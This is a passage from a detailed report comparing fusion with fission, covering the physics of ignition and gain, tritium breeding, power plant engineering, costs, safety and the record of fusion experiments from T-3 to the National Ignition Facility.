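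The same balance gives the scientific gain, Q, of a plasma that still relies on outside heating. Helium nuclei supply a fifth of the fusion power as heat, and outside heating adds $1/Q$ of it. If $x$ is the triple product as a fraction of its ignition value at the same temperature, then, leaving out radiation,

$$Q = \frac{5x}{1-x}$$

A plasma reaches a gain of 1 at a sixth of the triple product needed for ignition, 5 at half, 10 at two-thirds and 20 at four-fifths. Raising the gain from 1 to 10 therefore takes a fourfold increase in the triple product, but going from 10 to infinity takes only a further 50% increase. Steady progress in the triple product would look like a sudden leap on a graph of gain, so whether fusion appears to show a discontinuity depends on which measure is plotted.

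Real plasmas are harder to ignite than this model predicts, because they contain impurities and are hotter in the middle than at the edge. *Introduction to Stability and Turbulent Transport in Magnetic Confinement Fusion Plasmas* (2025) says that predicting the conditions for very high gain takes more detailed modelling.

### Why temperature is a separate requirement

A longer confinement time raises the triple product, but it can't make up for a temperature below a certain threshold. Electrons in a plasma radiate energy as X-rays when they pass close to nuclei. This loss and the heating from fusion both grow with the square of the density, so changing the density doesn't change which is larger. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that below 4.3 keV, or about 50 million °C, D-T plasma radiates more energy than its helium nuclei supply, so it couldn't ignite at any density, even with no other losses.

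Just above that limit, reactivity rises steeply with temperature. It grows more than eightfold between 5 and 10 keV, but levels off above about 50 keV. The heat the plasma has to hold keeps growing with temperature, so an overheated plasma also needs a higher triple product. With standard values for the reactivity, the required triple product is about six times the minimum at 5 keV and more than three times the minimum at 50 keV.

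Magnetic machines have a further reason to stay near 14 keV. A plasma's pressure is proportional to its density times its temperature, and above a certain pressure it becomes unstable. *Lawson Criterion*, a set of University of Texas lecture notes, uses this limit to explain why magnetic fusion researchers prefer the triple product to density times time. At a fixed pressure, doubling the temperature halves the density, which cuts the number of collisions to a quarter. The doubling therefore produces more fusion only if it makes the nuclei more than four times as reactive, which it does starting from 5 keV but not from 20.

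Wurzel and Hsu therefore advise readers to check the temperature behind any claim about a triple product. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has achieved a triple product above 10²¹ keV·s/m³. That would be enough for a gain of 1 at a suitable temperature, but its plasma was only at 2.6 keV. TFTR, in the United States, holds the triple-product record among tokamaks because its plasma was hotter than 40 keV, but the JET tokamak in Britain achieved a higher gain.

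### Why a disturbed plasma goes out

A fission reactor holds enough fuel for many months, and its operators have to keep the reaction from going too fast. A fusion plasma holds very little fuel. Post put the amount at a fraction of a milligram, but that figure is too low for a large steady reactor. At the density he gave, each cubic metre contains about one milligram. At his power output of 10 megawatts per cubic metre, a 3,000-megawatt plasma would fill 300 cubic metres and hold about a third of a gram. Even if all of it fused, it would last only about half a minute, so the plant has to keep adding fuel.

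The plasma also loses its heat within about a second unless something replaces it. If a burst of impurities or a magnet fault cools the plasma, the nuclei fuse less often, which reduces the heating and cools it further. Instabilities can end the reaction sooner. According to Post, the most violent instabilities threw the plasma out of early magnetic machines in microseconds, and weaker turbulence let it leak out in milliseconds.

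Supporters of fusion are right that its hazards differ in kind from those of fission. An unusually hot plasma can heat itself further for a while, but limits on pressure and fuel stop it from running away, so it has no equivalent of a fission reactor whose k rises above 1.0065. Fusion also leaves no fission fragments, although its neutrons make the surrounding structure radioactive, so a fusion plant would still produce some decay heat.

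A fusion reaction stops at the slightest disturbance, which is an advantage for safety but also makes the reaction difficult to start and sustain. Fusion engineers are still working out how to keep their reactors going, whereas fission engineers have had to work out how to shut theirs down safely.

### Why fission moved faster

German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. In October 1939 the US government set aside its first $6,000 for uranium and graphite, according to the history *The atomic bomb* (2026). The first self-sustaining chain reaction followed on 2 December 1942 in Chicago Pile-1, a stack of about 42 tonnes of uranium and 330 tonnes of graphite.

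The physicist Enrico Fermi, who led the work, could learn how a full-sized pile would behave from ones too small to sustain a reaction. In 1941 his group at Columbia University in New York built several such test piles. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) recounts that their measurements indicated even an infinite amount of the same material would not sustain a reaction, mainly because of impurities in the graphite. Purer graphite arrived in the spring of 1942 and very pure uranium oxide in August, and k for a pile with no leakage rose above 1 for the first time, to 1.04. From then on, the group mainly needed to build a pile large enough to keep leakage low.

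Fermi took measurements after each layer and extended the curve to find where the pile would become critical. By late November he knew it would be at the 56th layer, according to *Piles of piles* (2020). The builders added a 57th, and the pile became critical the next afternoon. Any one of its cadmium control rods could stop the reaction.

Fusion researchers had no guide like the test pile from which Fermi had calculated what a larger one would do. A small plasma experiment often revealed a new instability instead. Lawson's condition specified how long a plasma had to hold its heat, but not how long a given machine would hold it. Early theory was encouraging because it assumed that particles would leak across a strong magnetic field only by colliding with one another, at a rate orders of magnitude below what a reactor could tolerate. Real plasmas escaped much faster. Post describes years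 in which experiments with ring-shaped machines seemed to confirm an empirical rule that confinement would worsen as the plasma got hotter.

Fission also needed fewer steps between a self-sustaining reaction and useful power. Once a reactor is critical, its operators can raise the power up to the cooling system's limit and use the heat to boil water. The first electricity came on 20 December 1951, when the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I in Idaho lit four 200-watt bulbs. The next day it produced 100 kilowatts, enough for its own building. Smithsonian magazine's *On This Day in 1951, Four Illuminated Lightbulbs in Idaho* reports that officials called the power "incidental" to the reactor's purpose, which was to test whether it could make more nuclear fuel than it consumed.

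The usual date of 1951 is correct for the first significant amount of nuclear electricity, but probably not for the first of any amount. According to Atomic Tourism's *Atomic Snapshot* (2025), a small steam turbine attached to the X-10 reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, lit a single bulb in September 1948. This source is an enthusiasts' website, so the evidence is weak, but the earlier date would only make fission's progress look faster.

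Money and war also helped fission develop faster than fusion. Post put American spending on fusion in 1971 at about $30 million a year, or very roughly $175 million in 2014 dollars. At that rate, the United States would have needed more than a century to spend as much on fusion as it had on the Manhattan Project. But most of the wartime money went to making bomb material, and Fermi's group had found out what was wrong with its graphite before the project was fully under way. Funding helps explain how quickly the United States could obtain tonnes of pure graphite and uranium, but not why a stack of them could sustain a chain reaction at room temperature.

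### What the power balance leaves out

As Whyte and colleagues point out, Lawson's condition depends only on the fuel, density, temperature and confinement time, and it doesn't specify what determines that time. It also doesn't include costs. Because it leaves out so much, it applies to any way of confining a plasma.

Whyte and his colleagues propose a separate test of whether a plant's income would cover its costs. It depends on ten quantities, including the price of energy, the cost of components and how long the surface facing the plasma lasts. All the fusion energy passes through that surface and gradually damages it, so doubling the power per square metre halves its lifetime. Better plasma performance therefore doesn't raise a plant's income in proportion. They consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for a commercial plant, because the model leaves out some costs.

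The physics can't be used to predict a date for fusion power either. In 1971 Post knew Lawson's condition, understood why the early machines had failed and knew of encouraging results from the Soviet tokamak T-3. He described plasma turbulence as "the last hurdle before scientific feasibility". More than fifty years later, no magnetic fusion machine had reached a scientific gain of 1.

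## What power plant designs say: fuel, materials, safety and cost

A fusion power station needs more than a hot plasma, and engineers have published dozens of designs for the rest of the plant since the 1970s. The obvious fission plant to compare them with is the pressurised-water reactor, the most common type. Its pumps push water at high pressure through a core of uranium fuel, and the heated water boils a separate supply to drive a steam turbine. Most designs for deuterium-tritium (D-T) fusion plants also use a turbine, so they differ mainly in the machine that produces the heat.

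### A larger machine under heavier bombardment

The core of a pressurised-water reactor produces about 100 megawatts of heat per cubic metre. The plasma in ARIES-AT, a tokamak power plant that American researchers designed around 2000, would produce 5.3 megawatts per cubic metre, according to *ARIES-AT Engineering Design Parameters*. That is ambitious, since ITER should produce only 0.6. ARIES-AT would need about 330 cubic metres of plasma to supply as much heat as 20 cubic metres of reactor core, and its blanket, shielding and magnets would have to fit around it.

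The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power* concludes that a fusion reactor will always be larger than a fission reactor of the same output, and therefore more expensive. The association represents the fission industry, but the claim about size follows from the low density of plasma. The claim about cost is less certain because a large machine can be cheap if its parts are simple, though superconducting magnets and vacuum vessels are not simple.

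A D-T plant also has to cope with more neutrons. Each fusion releases one neutron and 17.6 MeV, while each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons and 200 MeV. For the same energy, the ratio of fusion neutrons to fission neutrons is

$$\frac{1/17.6}{2.5/200} \approx 4.5$$

A fusion neutron starts with 14.1 MeV, compared with about 2 MeV for a fission neutron. Neutrons carry 80% of the energy from D-T fusion but only about 2.5% of the energy from fission. In a fission reactor, most of the energy goes to fragments that stop inside the fuel, which operators replace every few years anyway. In a fusion plant, the neutrons must pass through the wall of the plasma chamber to heat the blanket, and they damage the wall on the way.

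Fast neutrons knock atoms out of position in a metal. The most energetic ones also produce helium inside it, which collects in bubbles and makes steel brittle. As a rule of thumb, one megawatt of fusion neutrons per square metre displaces every atom in a steel wall about ten times a year. The wall of ARIES-AT would receive 3.3 megawatts per square metre on average and 4.9 at the worst point, enough to displace each atom in steel there more than 30 times a year. Nobody has yet tested a structural material at such doses of fusion neutrons. Europe and Japan are still designing a facility for such tests, according to ITER's *FAQs*.

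The remaining fifth of the fusion energy heats the plasma and then has to leave it. In ARIES-AT, this heat and the heating supplied from outside add up to 384 megawatts. About 30% would leave as radiation, spread over the whole wall. Escaping particles would carry the other 268 megawatts along the magnetic field to the divertor, a set of armoured plates that covers only a small part of the chamber.

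Barabaschi writes in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* that ITER's divertor has to withstand 10–20 megawatts of heat per square metre. The surface of a fuel rod in a pressurised-water reactor transfers about 0.6 megawatts per square metre on average. To handle ITER's load, manufacturers have to join hundreds of thousands of tungsten tiles to a cooling structure and keep the surface accurate to a quarter of a millimetre over 1.5 metres, or exposed edges will melt. Prototypes have passed their heat tests, but ITER's pulses will last for minutes, whereas a power plant's divertor would have to survive for months or years.

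### Robots inside and steam outside

Damaged parts need replacing, and the neutrons will have made them too radioactive for people to approach. At a pressurised-water reactor, workers lift the lid off the vessel and exchange the fuel under water, which shields them from radiation. A tokamak's blanket and divertor sit inside a ring of magnets, so remotely operated machines have to bring them out through narrow openings. ITER's divertor will consist of 54 separate units, which carriers will move through three ports. Engineers have already done such work at the JET tokamak in Britain, but a power plant would need to do it quickly because it earns nothing while the robots are at work.

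Fusion has little advantage over fission in converting heat into electricity. A plant can convert more of its heat when the coolant is hotter, but the structural material usually limits the temperature. *Fusion for high-value heat production* (Ward, Majeed and Lopes Cardozo, 2025) lists outlet temperatures for more than a dozen blanket designs. A water-cooled design reaches 328 °C, about the same as the water leaving a pressurised-water fission reactor. Several helium-cooled designs reach about 500 °C, and a few with advanced materials, including ARIES-AT, are intended to reach 900–1,100 °C. All of these blankets are still in development.

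*Exploring the fusion power plant design space* (2025) used a computer to choose between steam and gas turbines for a tokamak plant and found efficiencies of 34–41%, compared with about 33% for a pressurised-water fission plant. The gas turbines were a few percentage points more efficient, but the study suggests that builders may prefer steam because the industry already knows how to make the equipment.

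### Tritium: a fuel that plants must make themselves

Running a plant at one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of fusion power for a year takes 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules. The number of D-T reactions is

$$\frac{3.16\times10^{16}}{17.6 \times 1.6\times10^{-13}} \approx 1.1\times10^{28}$$

Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus with a mass of 5.0 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms, so the plant burns about 56 kilograms of tritium a year. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, estimate that a plant delivering one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms a year. It would need more tritium because it would lose most of its heat as it generated electricity.

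The world has far less tritium than that for civilian use. Almost all of it comes from CANDU reactors, Canadian heavy-water fission reactors that make tritium as a by-product. ITER says the stock from these reactors never exceeds 20 kilograms, and Rafelski and Steinmetz put the commercial stock at about 30. These amounts would run the one-gigawatt fusion machine for about four to six months. Stored tritium also decays at about 5.5% a year. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) estimates that 40 CANDU reactors need a year to make enough tritium for two to four weeks of running at equal power.

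A fusion plant therefore has to make its own tritium in the breeding blanket, mostly from lithium-6, the lighter of lithium's two natural forms. Each lithium-6 reaction releases another 4.8 MeV. The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium nuclei the blanket makes for each one the plasma burns. If every neutron made one tritium nucleus, the ratio would be 1.

That isn't enough, because steel absorbs some neutrons, others escape through openings for heating and maintenance, and some tritium decays or gets stuck in the machinery. A growing industry also needs a surplus to start new plants. A plant that burned 160 kilograms of tritium a year and replaced only 95% of it would have to buy eight kilograms a year, or between a quarter and two-fifths of the world's present stock. Designers make up for the losses by adding beryllium or lead to the blanket, because a fast neutron can knock two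 neutrons out of these metals. Fast neutrons can also make tritium from lithium-7, the more common form of lithium, without being used up.

Experts disagree about whether a fusion plant can breed as much tritium as it uses. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) calls a self-sustaining tritium cycle "absolutely impossible", based on a comparison of the breeding ratio plants require with the ratio simulations predict. *MANTA* (2024), a design for a pilot plant, has a predicted ratio of 1.15 and needs at least 1.02. Its designers calculate that even at 1.10 it could supply enough tritium to start a similar plant every six months. Rafelski and Steinmetz, who favour other fuels, accept that breeding is scientifically possible but consider it arguably harder than making today's experiments commercially viable. The designs suggest that "impossible" is too strong, but their ratios come from computer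 models. ITER will test four types of breeding module but will not try to supply its own fuel.

Even a plant that breeds enough tritium needs a starting stock, because only a few per cent of the tritium burns each time it passes through the plasma. If 2% burned, the one-gigawatt machine would have to pump out, purify and return nearly eight kilograms of unburned tritium a day. The plant needs enough tritium to fill this loop until its own supply builds up.

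Estimates of the starting tritium stock differ widely. MANTA would need 440 grams. *Yinsen* (2026), a design for ships and remote sites, needs about 0.43 grams per megawatt of fusion power, though this depends heavily on how long tritium stays in the equipment that separates hydrogen isotopes. Figures in *On the Relationship Between Plasma and Tritium Fuel Cycle Through Matter Injection* (2026) imply two to three kilograms, or less if more of the exhaust returns to the plasma without full processing. *Simultaneous Enhancement of Tritium Burn Efficiency and Fusion Power* (2024) cites estimates that pilot plants other than ITER will have only about 15 kilograms to share after 2050. That would start more than 30 plants like MANTA but only five that need three kilograms each. Burning a larger share of the tritium on each pass through the plasma would reduce the starting stock, but it usually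 lowers the fusion power.

Lithium is plentiful. *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (2026) calculates that ten thousand fusion plants would hold a small fraction of the lithium in a billion electric cars. But just 7.5% of natural lithium is lithium-6, and many blanket designs need a much higher share. ITER's test modules will use lithium enriched to about 50% lithium-6. Suppliers can enrich enough for those tests, but later fusion plants will probably need new enrichment factories.

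### How much electricity is left to sell

ITER's best-known target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of plasma heating. It has no generator, but Japan's JT-60 fusion group worked out what would happen if it had one. Krivit (2018), in *Appendix A — ITER Power Values*, reproduces the calculation:

| Step | Calculation | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Total heat, including 20% extra from reactions in surrounding materials | 500 × 1.2 | 600 |
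| Electricity generated at 33% efficiency | 600 × 0.33 | about 200 |
| Electricity for plasma heating at 40% efficiency | 50 ÷ 0.4 | 125 |
| Electricity for everything else on site | 200 − 125 | 75 |
| Net electricity | 200 − 125 − 75 | about 0 |

The result depends on what one counts. The 50 megawatts of heating also end up as heat, which would add about 17 megawatts of electricity. But ITER's *Power supply* puts the site's lowest demand at 110 megawatts, most of it for cooling water and refrigeration. With that figure instead of 75, the result is a loss of about 20 megawatts. A critic's submission to the US National Academies estimates the output at two-thirds of the power ITER would use.

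Krivit, a journalist and persistent critic of ITER, objects that its spokesmen let the public believe the whole machine would produce ten times the power it consumed. He has a point, since a copy of a press release from ITER (2024) gives the 500 megawatts of heat as equivalent to about 200 megawatts of electricity, enough for 200,000 homes. That passage doesn't subtract the power the machine itself would use. The calculation doesn't count against ITER as an experiment, though, because ITER's purpose is to study the plasma.

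A power plant can have more electricity to sell if it raises the gain, uses more efficient equipment or runs at a higher temperature. ARIES-AT would generate 1,161 megawatts and use 161 itself, leaving 1,000 to sell. But the design assumes that 59% of the heat becomes electricity, which depends on its 1,100 °C blanket. With the same plasma and a steam cycle that converts 34% of the heat, it would have only about 510 megawatts to sell.

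*Electric Power Enhancement using Spin-Polarized Fuel in Fusion Power Plants* (2025) considers a smaller plant like ARC, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' planned power station. It would generate 283 megawatts of electricity, use 93 to run itself and sell the other 190. A pressurised-water fission plant uses only about 5% of its own electricity, but Ward and colleagues warn that the share in fusion plants may typically reach 50%. Refrigeration and some other systems run even when the plasma is off, so a plant that stops often could sell no electricity over its lifetime.

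Laser fusion is further behind on this measure. The best shot at the National Ignition Facility released 8.6 million joules. By an optimistic estimate from Harvard's Belfer Center, that could produce 5 million joules of electricity, about an eightieth of what the shot consumed. Newer lasers would waste far less energy.

### Accidents and waste

Fusion's strongest advantage over fission is its safety in severe accidents. The core of a large pressurised-water reactor contains tens of tonnes of fuel, which decay heat can melt if cooling fails, whereas a fusion plasma goes out when something disturbs it. ITER says its radiation barriers would survive a complete loss of cooling water, and even a fire in its tritium building would not require evacuating people nearby. These are the operator's conclusions, but the French nuclear regulator examined the safety case in detail before the government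 licensed the site in 2012.

Fusion power plants would be more hazardous than ITER in some ways. They would run for most of the year, so their structures would become more radioactive, and they would process much more tritium. ITER may hold at most four kilograms of tritium. Tritium behaves chemically like ordinary hydrogen, so it seeps through hot metal and can replace the hydrogen in water that people and animals drink. A plant would have to prevent small leaks in daily operation as well as large ones in an accident. The magnets also store a lot of energy, and if they fail, it could wreck expensive equipment, though ITER says this wouldn't threaten the radiation barrier.

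Fission and fusion also produce different kinds of waste. A large fission reactor discharges roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, some of which remains dangerous for many thousands of years. Fusion's burnt fuel is helium, which is harmless. Its radioactive waste consists of machine parts contaminated with tritium or damaged by neutrons. ITER says that most of the radioactive substances in its waste have half-lives under ten years, and that the materials could be fit for recycling within a century.

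The materials determine how far this holds for power plants. Neutrons can turn small impurities in steel into long-lived radioactive substances, and Rafelski and Steinmetz argue that fast neutrons will recreate the contamination problem that fusion was supposed to avoid. Developers have made steels that stay radioactive for less time, but reducing that time to a century is still a research goal for reactor materials. Fusion plants will also produce a lot of waste, since ITER alone expects 30,000 tonnes when it closes. Fusion would produce more tonnes of waste than fission, but the waste would be less dangerous, and there would probably be nothing as hazardous as spent fuel to isolate.

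### Weapons and licensing

Fusion power carries some proliferation risk, although the ITER project says it "presents no risk of nuclear proliferation" because it uses no uranium or plutonium. Rafelski and Steinmetz see serious concerns because D-T fusion shares its basic physics and much of its infrastructure with thermonuclear weapons. Tritium can't make a bomb by itself, but weapon states use it to increase the power of fission bombs. *ITER*, a 2004 paper on fusion and nuclear weapons, argued that the tritium stock at every power plant would matter for this reason. Someone could also misuse a plant's neutrons to turn uranium into plutonium.

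Fission poses a greater risk of spreading nuclear weapons than fusion does. Fission reactors make plutonium in normal operation, and the plants that enrich their uranium can also enrich it for weapons. A fusion plant has no legitimate need for uranium, so inspectors would have good reason to be suspicious if they found any. Fusion lowers the risk as long as inspectors have access.

In April 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion under its rules for by-product materials instead of its rules for fission reactors. The by-product rules cover radioactive substances in hospitals, industry and particle accelerators. Congress put the decision into law the following year. A developer will still have to show that it can contain tritium, protect workers and dispose of waste, but it won't have to go through a process designed for reactors whose cores could melt.

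France licensed ITER as a full nuclear installation. The regulator's technical advisers sent ITER 800 questions, and later stages of work have been going through approval ever since. In April 2026 the regulator agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from the usual rules for pressure equipment, which suggests it too is adapting its requirements to fusion.

### What the cost studies assume

Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter*, collected figures from 56 studies of fusion costs published between 1975 and 2024 and converted them to 2018 dollars. For magnetic fusion, the average construction cost before interest was $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth. They then ran 10,000 simulations for each type and stage of plant, drawing construction and operating costs at random from the range in the literature:

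| Type of plant | Cost of electricity per megawatt-hour (2018 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Magnetic, first plant | $207 |
| Magnetic, tenth plant | $115 |
| Laser and other inertial, tenth plant | $110 |
| Combined magnetic and inertial, tenth plant | $144 |

The simulations assume a 7% cost of capital, construction in six to eight years, and output at 75–90% of full capacity. Cutting the cost of capital to 3% or 5% lowers the cost estimates by 19–38%. The estimates exclude waste, decommissioning and the replacement of worn parts, partly to avoid double counting. If operating budgets don't already cover new walls and divertors, the estimates understate fusion's cost.

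Building and financing the first magnetic fusion plant accounts for almost nine-tenths of the cost of its electricity, and fuel costs almost nothing. Such a plant has to run nearly all the time to keep that cost down. If it averaged 50% of its full output instead of 75%, its electricity would cost nearly one and a half times as much.

The fall in cost from the first plant to the tenth is just as uncertain. For magnetic fusion, it implies a learning rate of 19.5% per doubling in the number of plants. Böhnlein and colleagues find 20.7% for the combined approach and 30% for inertial fusion. The last two figures deserve little weight because nobody had published a first-plant cost for either approach. The researchers estimated those costs by adding 30% to the magnetic first-plant cost for inertial fusion and 50% for the combined approach.

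Historical learning rates for fission range from 2% to 15%, and in some countries costs rose as builders gained experience. According to the IET's *fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that fusion's costs will probably fall more slowly than forecasters had assumed. News reports give their estimate as the 2–8% already quoted, but Böhnlein and colleagues give it as 8–20%. If the first magnetic plant costs $12,592 per kilowatt, the tenth would cost about $11,800 at a 2% learning rate and $9,500 at 8%, compared with the $6,086 in the studies.

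Costing methods have improved since many of these studies appeared. *A costing framework for fusion power plants* (Woodruff, 2026) describes work for a US government agency that began with the capital cost of the machine and later treated indirect costs explicitly. The work also replaced rules of thumb from the ARIES studies with part-by-part estimates for magnets, lasers and power supplies. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) identifies these items as the largest costs in the fusion core. More detailed estimates should make it easier to see which parts of a design are expensive, but no one can check them against the actual cost of a finished plant.

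### A costlier way to boil water?

Sceptics argue that fusion plants would boil water to make electricity, as fission plants do, but at greater expense. Fuel is a small part of the cost of fission electricity, so even free fuel would save little. A fusion plant would still need a turbine, generator, cooling system and grid connection, and it would replace a compact reactor vessel with magnets, robots and equipment to produce tritium. Böhnlein and colleagues find that even optimistic projections put fusion in roughly the same price range as present-day fission, which they say can't compete with renewables and batteries. They urge governments to concentrate on renewables instead.

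Supporters reply that simpler licensing will make fusion cheaper to build. Lighter rules could shorten construction, allow factories to repeat a design with fewer changes and let plants be built closer to their customers. This is plausible, and the American decision strengthens the argument, but lighter rules won't make the magnets cheaper. No study has yet measured the saving, because no company has taken a commercial fusion plant through the whole process.

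Smaller machines with stronger magnets are another possible answer. The current ARC design has a magnetic field of 11.4 tesla, about twice ITER's, and a ring with a radius of 4.62 metres, compared with ITER's 6.2. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak via plasma composition* (2026) reports predictions of about 900–1,300 megawatts of fusion power, around twice ITER's target, with the more detailed models generally giving lower figures. Concentrating the power makes the neutron problem worse. If the two chambers have similar shapes, each square metre of ARC's wall would take four to six times as many neutrons as ITER's, so a cheaper machine might need its inner parts replaced more often.

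Direct conversion would generate electricity without boiling water. Helion, an American company, plans to let the expanding plasma push against a magnetic field and drive a current in the surrounding coils. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports Helion's claim that it can recover electricity this way at over 95% efficiency. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says direct conversion would be a real advantage if it works.

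The method suits D-T fuel badly, because a magnetic field can't capture the neutrons' energy. Helion eventually wants to use deuterium and helium-3, which avoid most of this problem. But that fuel needs about 200 million °C, and helium-3 is extremely scarce. John Slough, a physicist who co-founded Helion and later broke with it, considers the plan physically implausible. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, replies that Slough's models are out of date. The company has published no results confirming net power from its latest machine.

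Ward and colleagues suggest selling heat instead of electricity. A plant that sells electricity loses most of its heat in the turbine. If the turbine is 40% efficient, for example, selling heat earns more whenever a unit of heat sells for more than 40% of the price of a unit of electricity. Fission reactors can sell heat too, but licensing makes it hard to build them next to factories, so fusion's lighter rules could matter more for selling heat than for selling electricity. However, many industrial processes need temperatures above 700 °C, which most blanket designs can't reach.

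### Fusion and fission, measure by measure

Paper designs can show whether a plant is consistent with known physics and where its difficulties lie, but not how reliable it will be or what it will cost. Reliability depends on how often parts fail and how long robots take to replace them, and cost depends heavily on reliability. Only operating plants can supply failure rates and replacement times. AI Impacts calculated the size of jumps in past technologies in years of progress, but without data from operating plants nobody can do the same here for most measures. The ratings below are therefore judgements about how a D-T plant compares with a pressurised-water reactor.

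| Measure | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram of fuel | Modest gain | About four times as much, but fuel is already a small cost |
| Secure fuel supply | Unknown | Lithium is plentiful, but no one has run a full breeding blanket |
| Power density | No gain | About 5 megawatts per cubic metre in an ambitious design, compared with 100 |
| Neutron damage | No gain | 4.5 times as many neutrons for the same energy, each with seven times the energy |
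| Turning heat into electricity | Modest gain | 34–41% in a recent study, compared with about 33% |
| Electricity the plant uses itself | No gain | 14–33% in two designs, compared with about 5% |
| Severe accidents | Large jump | No runaway chain reaction and no core full of fission fragments |
| Long-lived waste | Large jump | No spent fuel, if steels with low activation perform as hoped |
| Weapons proliferation | Modest gain | No need for uranium or plutonium, but tritium and neutrons need safeguards |
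| Licensing | Modest gain | Lighter rules in the United States, with little experience of using them |
| Reliability | Unknown | No fusion power plant has operated |
| Cost of electricity | Unknown | Projections are close to the cost of fission and assume fast learning |

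## What fusion experiments have achieved

No fusion experiment has yet produced the plasma that plant designs assume, and none has delivered net electricity, so researchers mainly measure progress by the triple product and the scientific gain. In 2022 Wurzel and Hsu compiled both measures for machines going back to the 1950s, and their 2025 update added newer results.

### Which results count

Wurzel and Hsu accept only results published in peer-reviewed journals, apart from a few exceptions that they mark. The density, temperature and confinement time must come from one shot or from several that closely reproduce one another. Otherwise a laboratory could multiply the temperature of its hottest plasma by the confinement time of its best-insulated one and report a record that no single plasma had reached. They also warn that advocates of a concept sometimes use the pulse length in place of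 the confinement time. For a plasma that lasts ten seconds but loses its heat in a tenth of a second, this would make the result a hundred times too high.

In their table of gains, Wurzel and Hsu count only fusion energy that a machine actually released. Many experiments run on deuterium alone, and their teams estimate how the same plasma would have performed with tritium. Wurzel and Hsu exclude those estimates, and their table includes only two magnetic machines, JET and TFTR (the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor).

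Teams have also counted heating power differently. While a plasma is warming up, some of the power raises its temperature. The teams at JET and at Japan's JT-60 subtracted that part, which makes the gain look higher. Wurzel and Hsu count all the heating power, as the TFTR team did, so that a gain of 1 means the same thing for every magnetic machine.

### The tokamak record, 1969 to 1995

The tokamak's triple product rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years. The table shows some of the record-setting machines, with doubling times calculated from Wurzel and Hsu's data:

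| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.9 years |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 9 years |

TFTR set the last record on 17 February 1995, according to the data table in Wurzel and Hsu's update, although their text gives the year as 1996. The nuclei in the plasma were at 43 keV, or about 500 million °C, but the shot produced only 2.8 megawatts of fusion power from 17 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.16. TFTR's best gain, 0.28, came nine months earlier in a plasma with a triple product a third lower.

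JET still holds the tokamak record for gain. On 31 October 1997 it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.63, even though its triple product was only about 60% of TFTR's record. Wurzel and Hsu expect gain to rise with the triple product only between roughly 10 and 30 keV. JET's plasma was within that range, at 28 keV, and TFTR's record plasma was well above it.

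JET later set two records for the total energy from one pulse, with 59 megajoules in December 2021 and 69 megajoules in October 2023. The pulses lasted five or six seconds at 10 to 13 megawatts of fusion power. The gains were 0.33 and 0.37, about half the 1997 figure. The team was practising long pulses and ways of running ITER, not trying for a record gain. JET's heating systems put in nearly 190 megajoules to produce the 69 megajoules, which equal about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat.

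### Why the record stalled

The usual explanation for the slowdown is cost, and Wurzel and Hsu repeat it. They find that fusion concepts tend to improve quickly at first, then slow down as they approach a gain of 1 because the next machine becomes extremely expensive. They put the cost of ITER at more than $25 billion. Most newer tokamaks have had other purposes. For example, EAST, a Chinese machine, has superconducting magnets that let it hold a plasma for many minutes. Its best triple product in their collection is 9.6 × 10¹⁸, about 1% of TFTR's.

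Money probably isn't the whole explanation. The doubling time was already lengthening in the 1980s, while laboratories were still opening larger machines. Each doubling could have cost more, or the physics could have been getting harder, and the old data don't show which. Results from a much more capable tokamak would help answer that. ITER's projected triple product is 7.4 × 10²¹, more than nine times TFTR's record, mostly because the plasma should hold its heat for 3.7 seconds instead of 0.28. Wurzel and Hsu's update lists that result for 2039 and SPARC, a smaller private tokamak, for 2027.

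Some private companies are now making rapid early progress, as tokamaks did in the 1970s. TAE Technologies, which confines plasma in a ring held partly by the plasma's own magnetic field, raised its triple product more than fiftyfold between 2017 and 2021, to 2.3 × 10¹⁷. Zap Energy, which squeezes a thin column of plasma by passing a current through it, reached about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, though this figure is uncertain because Wurzel and Hsu had to assume the confinement time. Tokamaks had reached these two levels by 1972 and 1974, respectively.

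An experiment by General Fusion, a Canadian company, shows that a promising idea can fail solely because the plasma loses its heat too quickly. The company used explosives to crush a metal chamber around a plasma, which should have compressed and heated it. The density rose almost 200-fold, but the temperature of the nuclei rose only from 600 to 629 electronvolts. The compression took 139 microseconds, while the electrons lost their heat in about 50.

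### The laser that passed breakeven

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is the only machine to have passed a scientific gain of 1. It had been running for 12 years before it came close, with a shot on 8 August 2021 that yielded 1.3 megajoules, almost eight times the previous record of 170 kilojoules.

The size of that jump, measured by the method AI Impacts used for past technologies, depends on the curve fitted to the earlier shots. If NIF's gain grew by a fixed amount each year from 2013, the shot was more than 50 years ahead of the trend. Growth by a fixed percentage each year fits the earlier shots better and puts the shot about six years ahead, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

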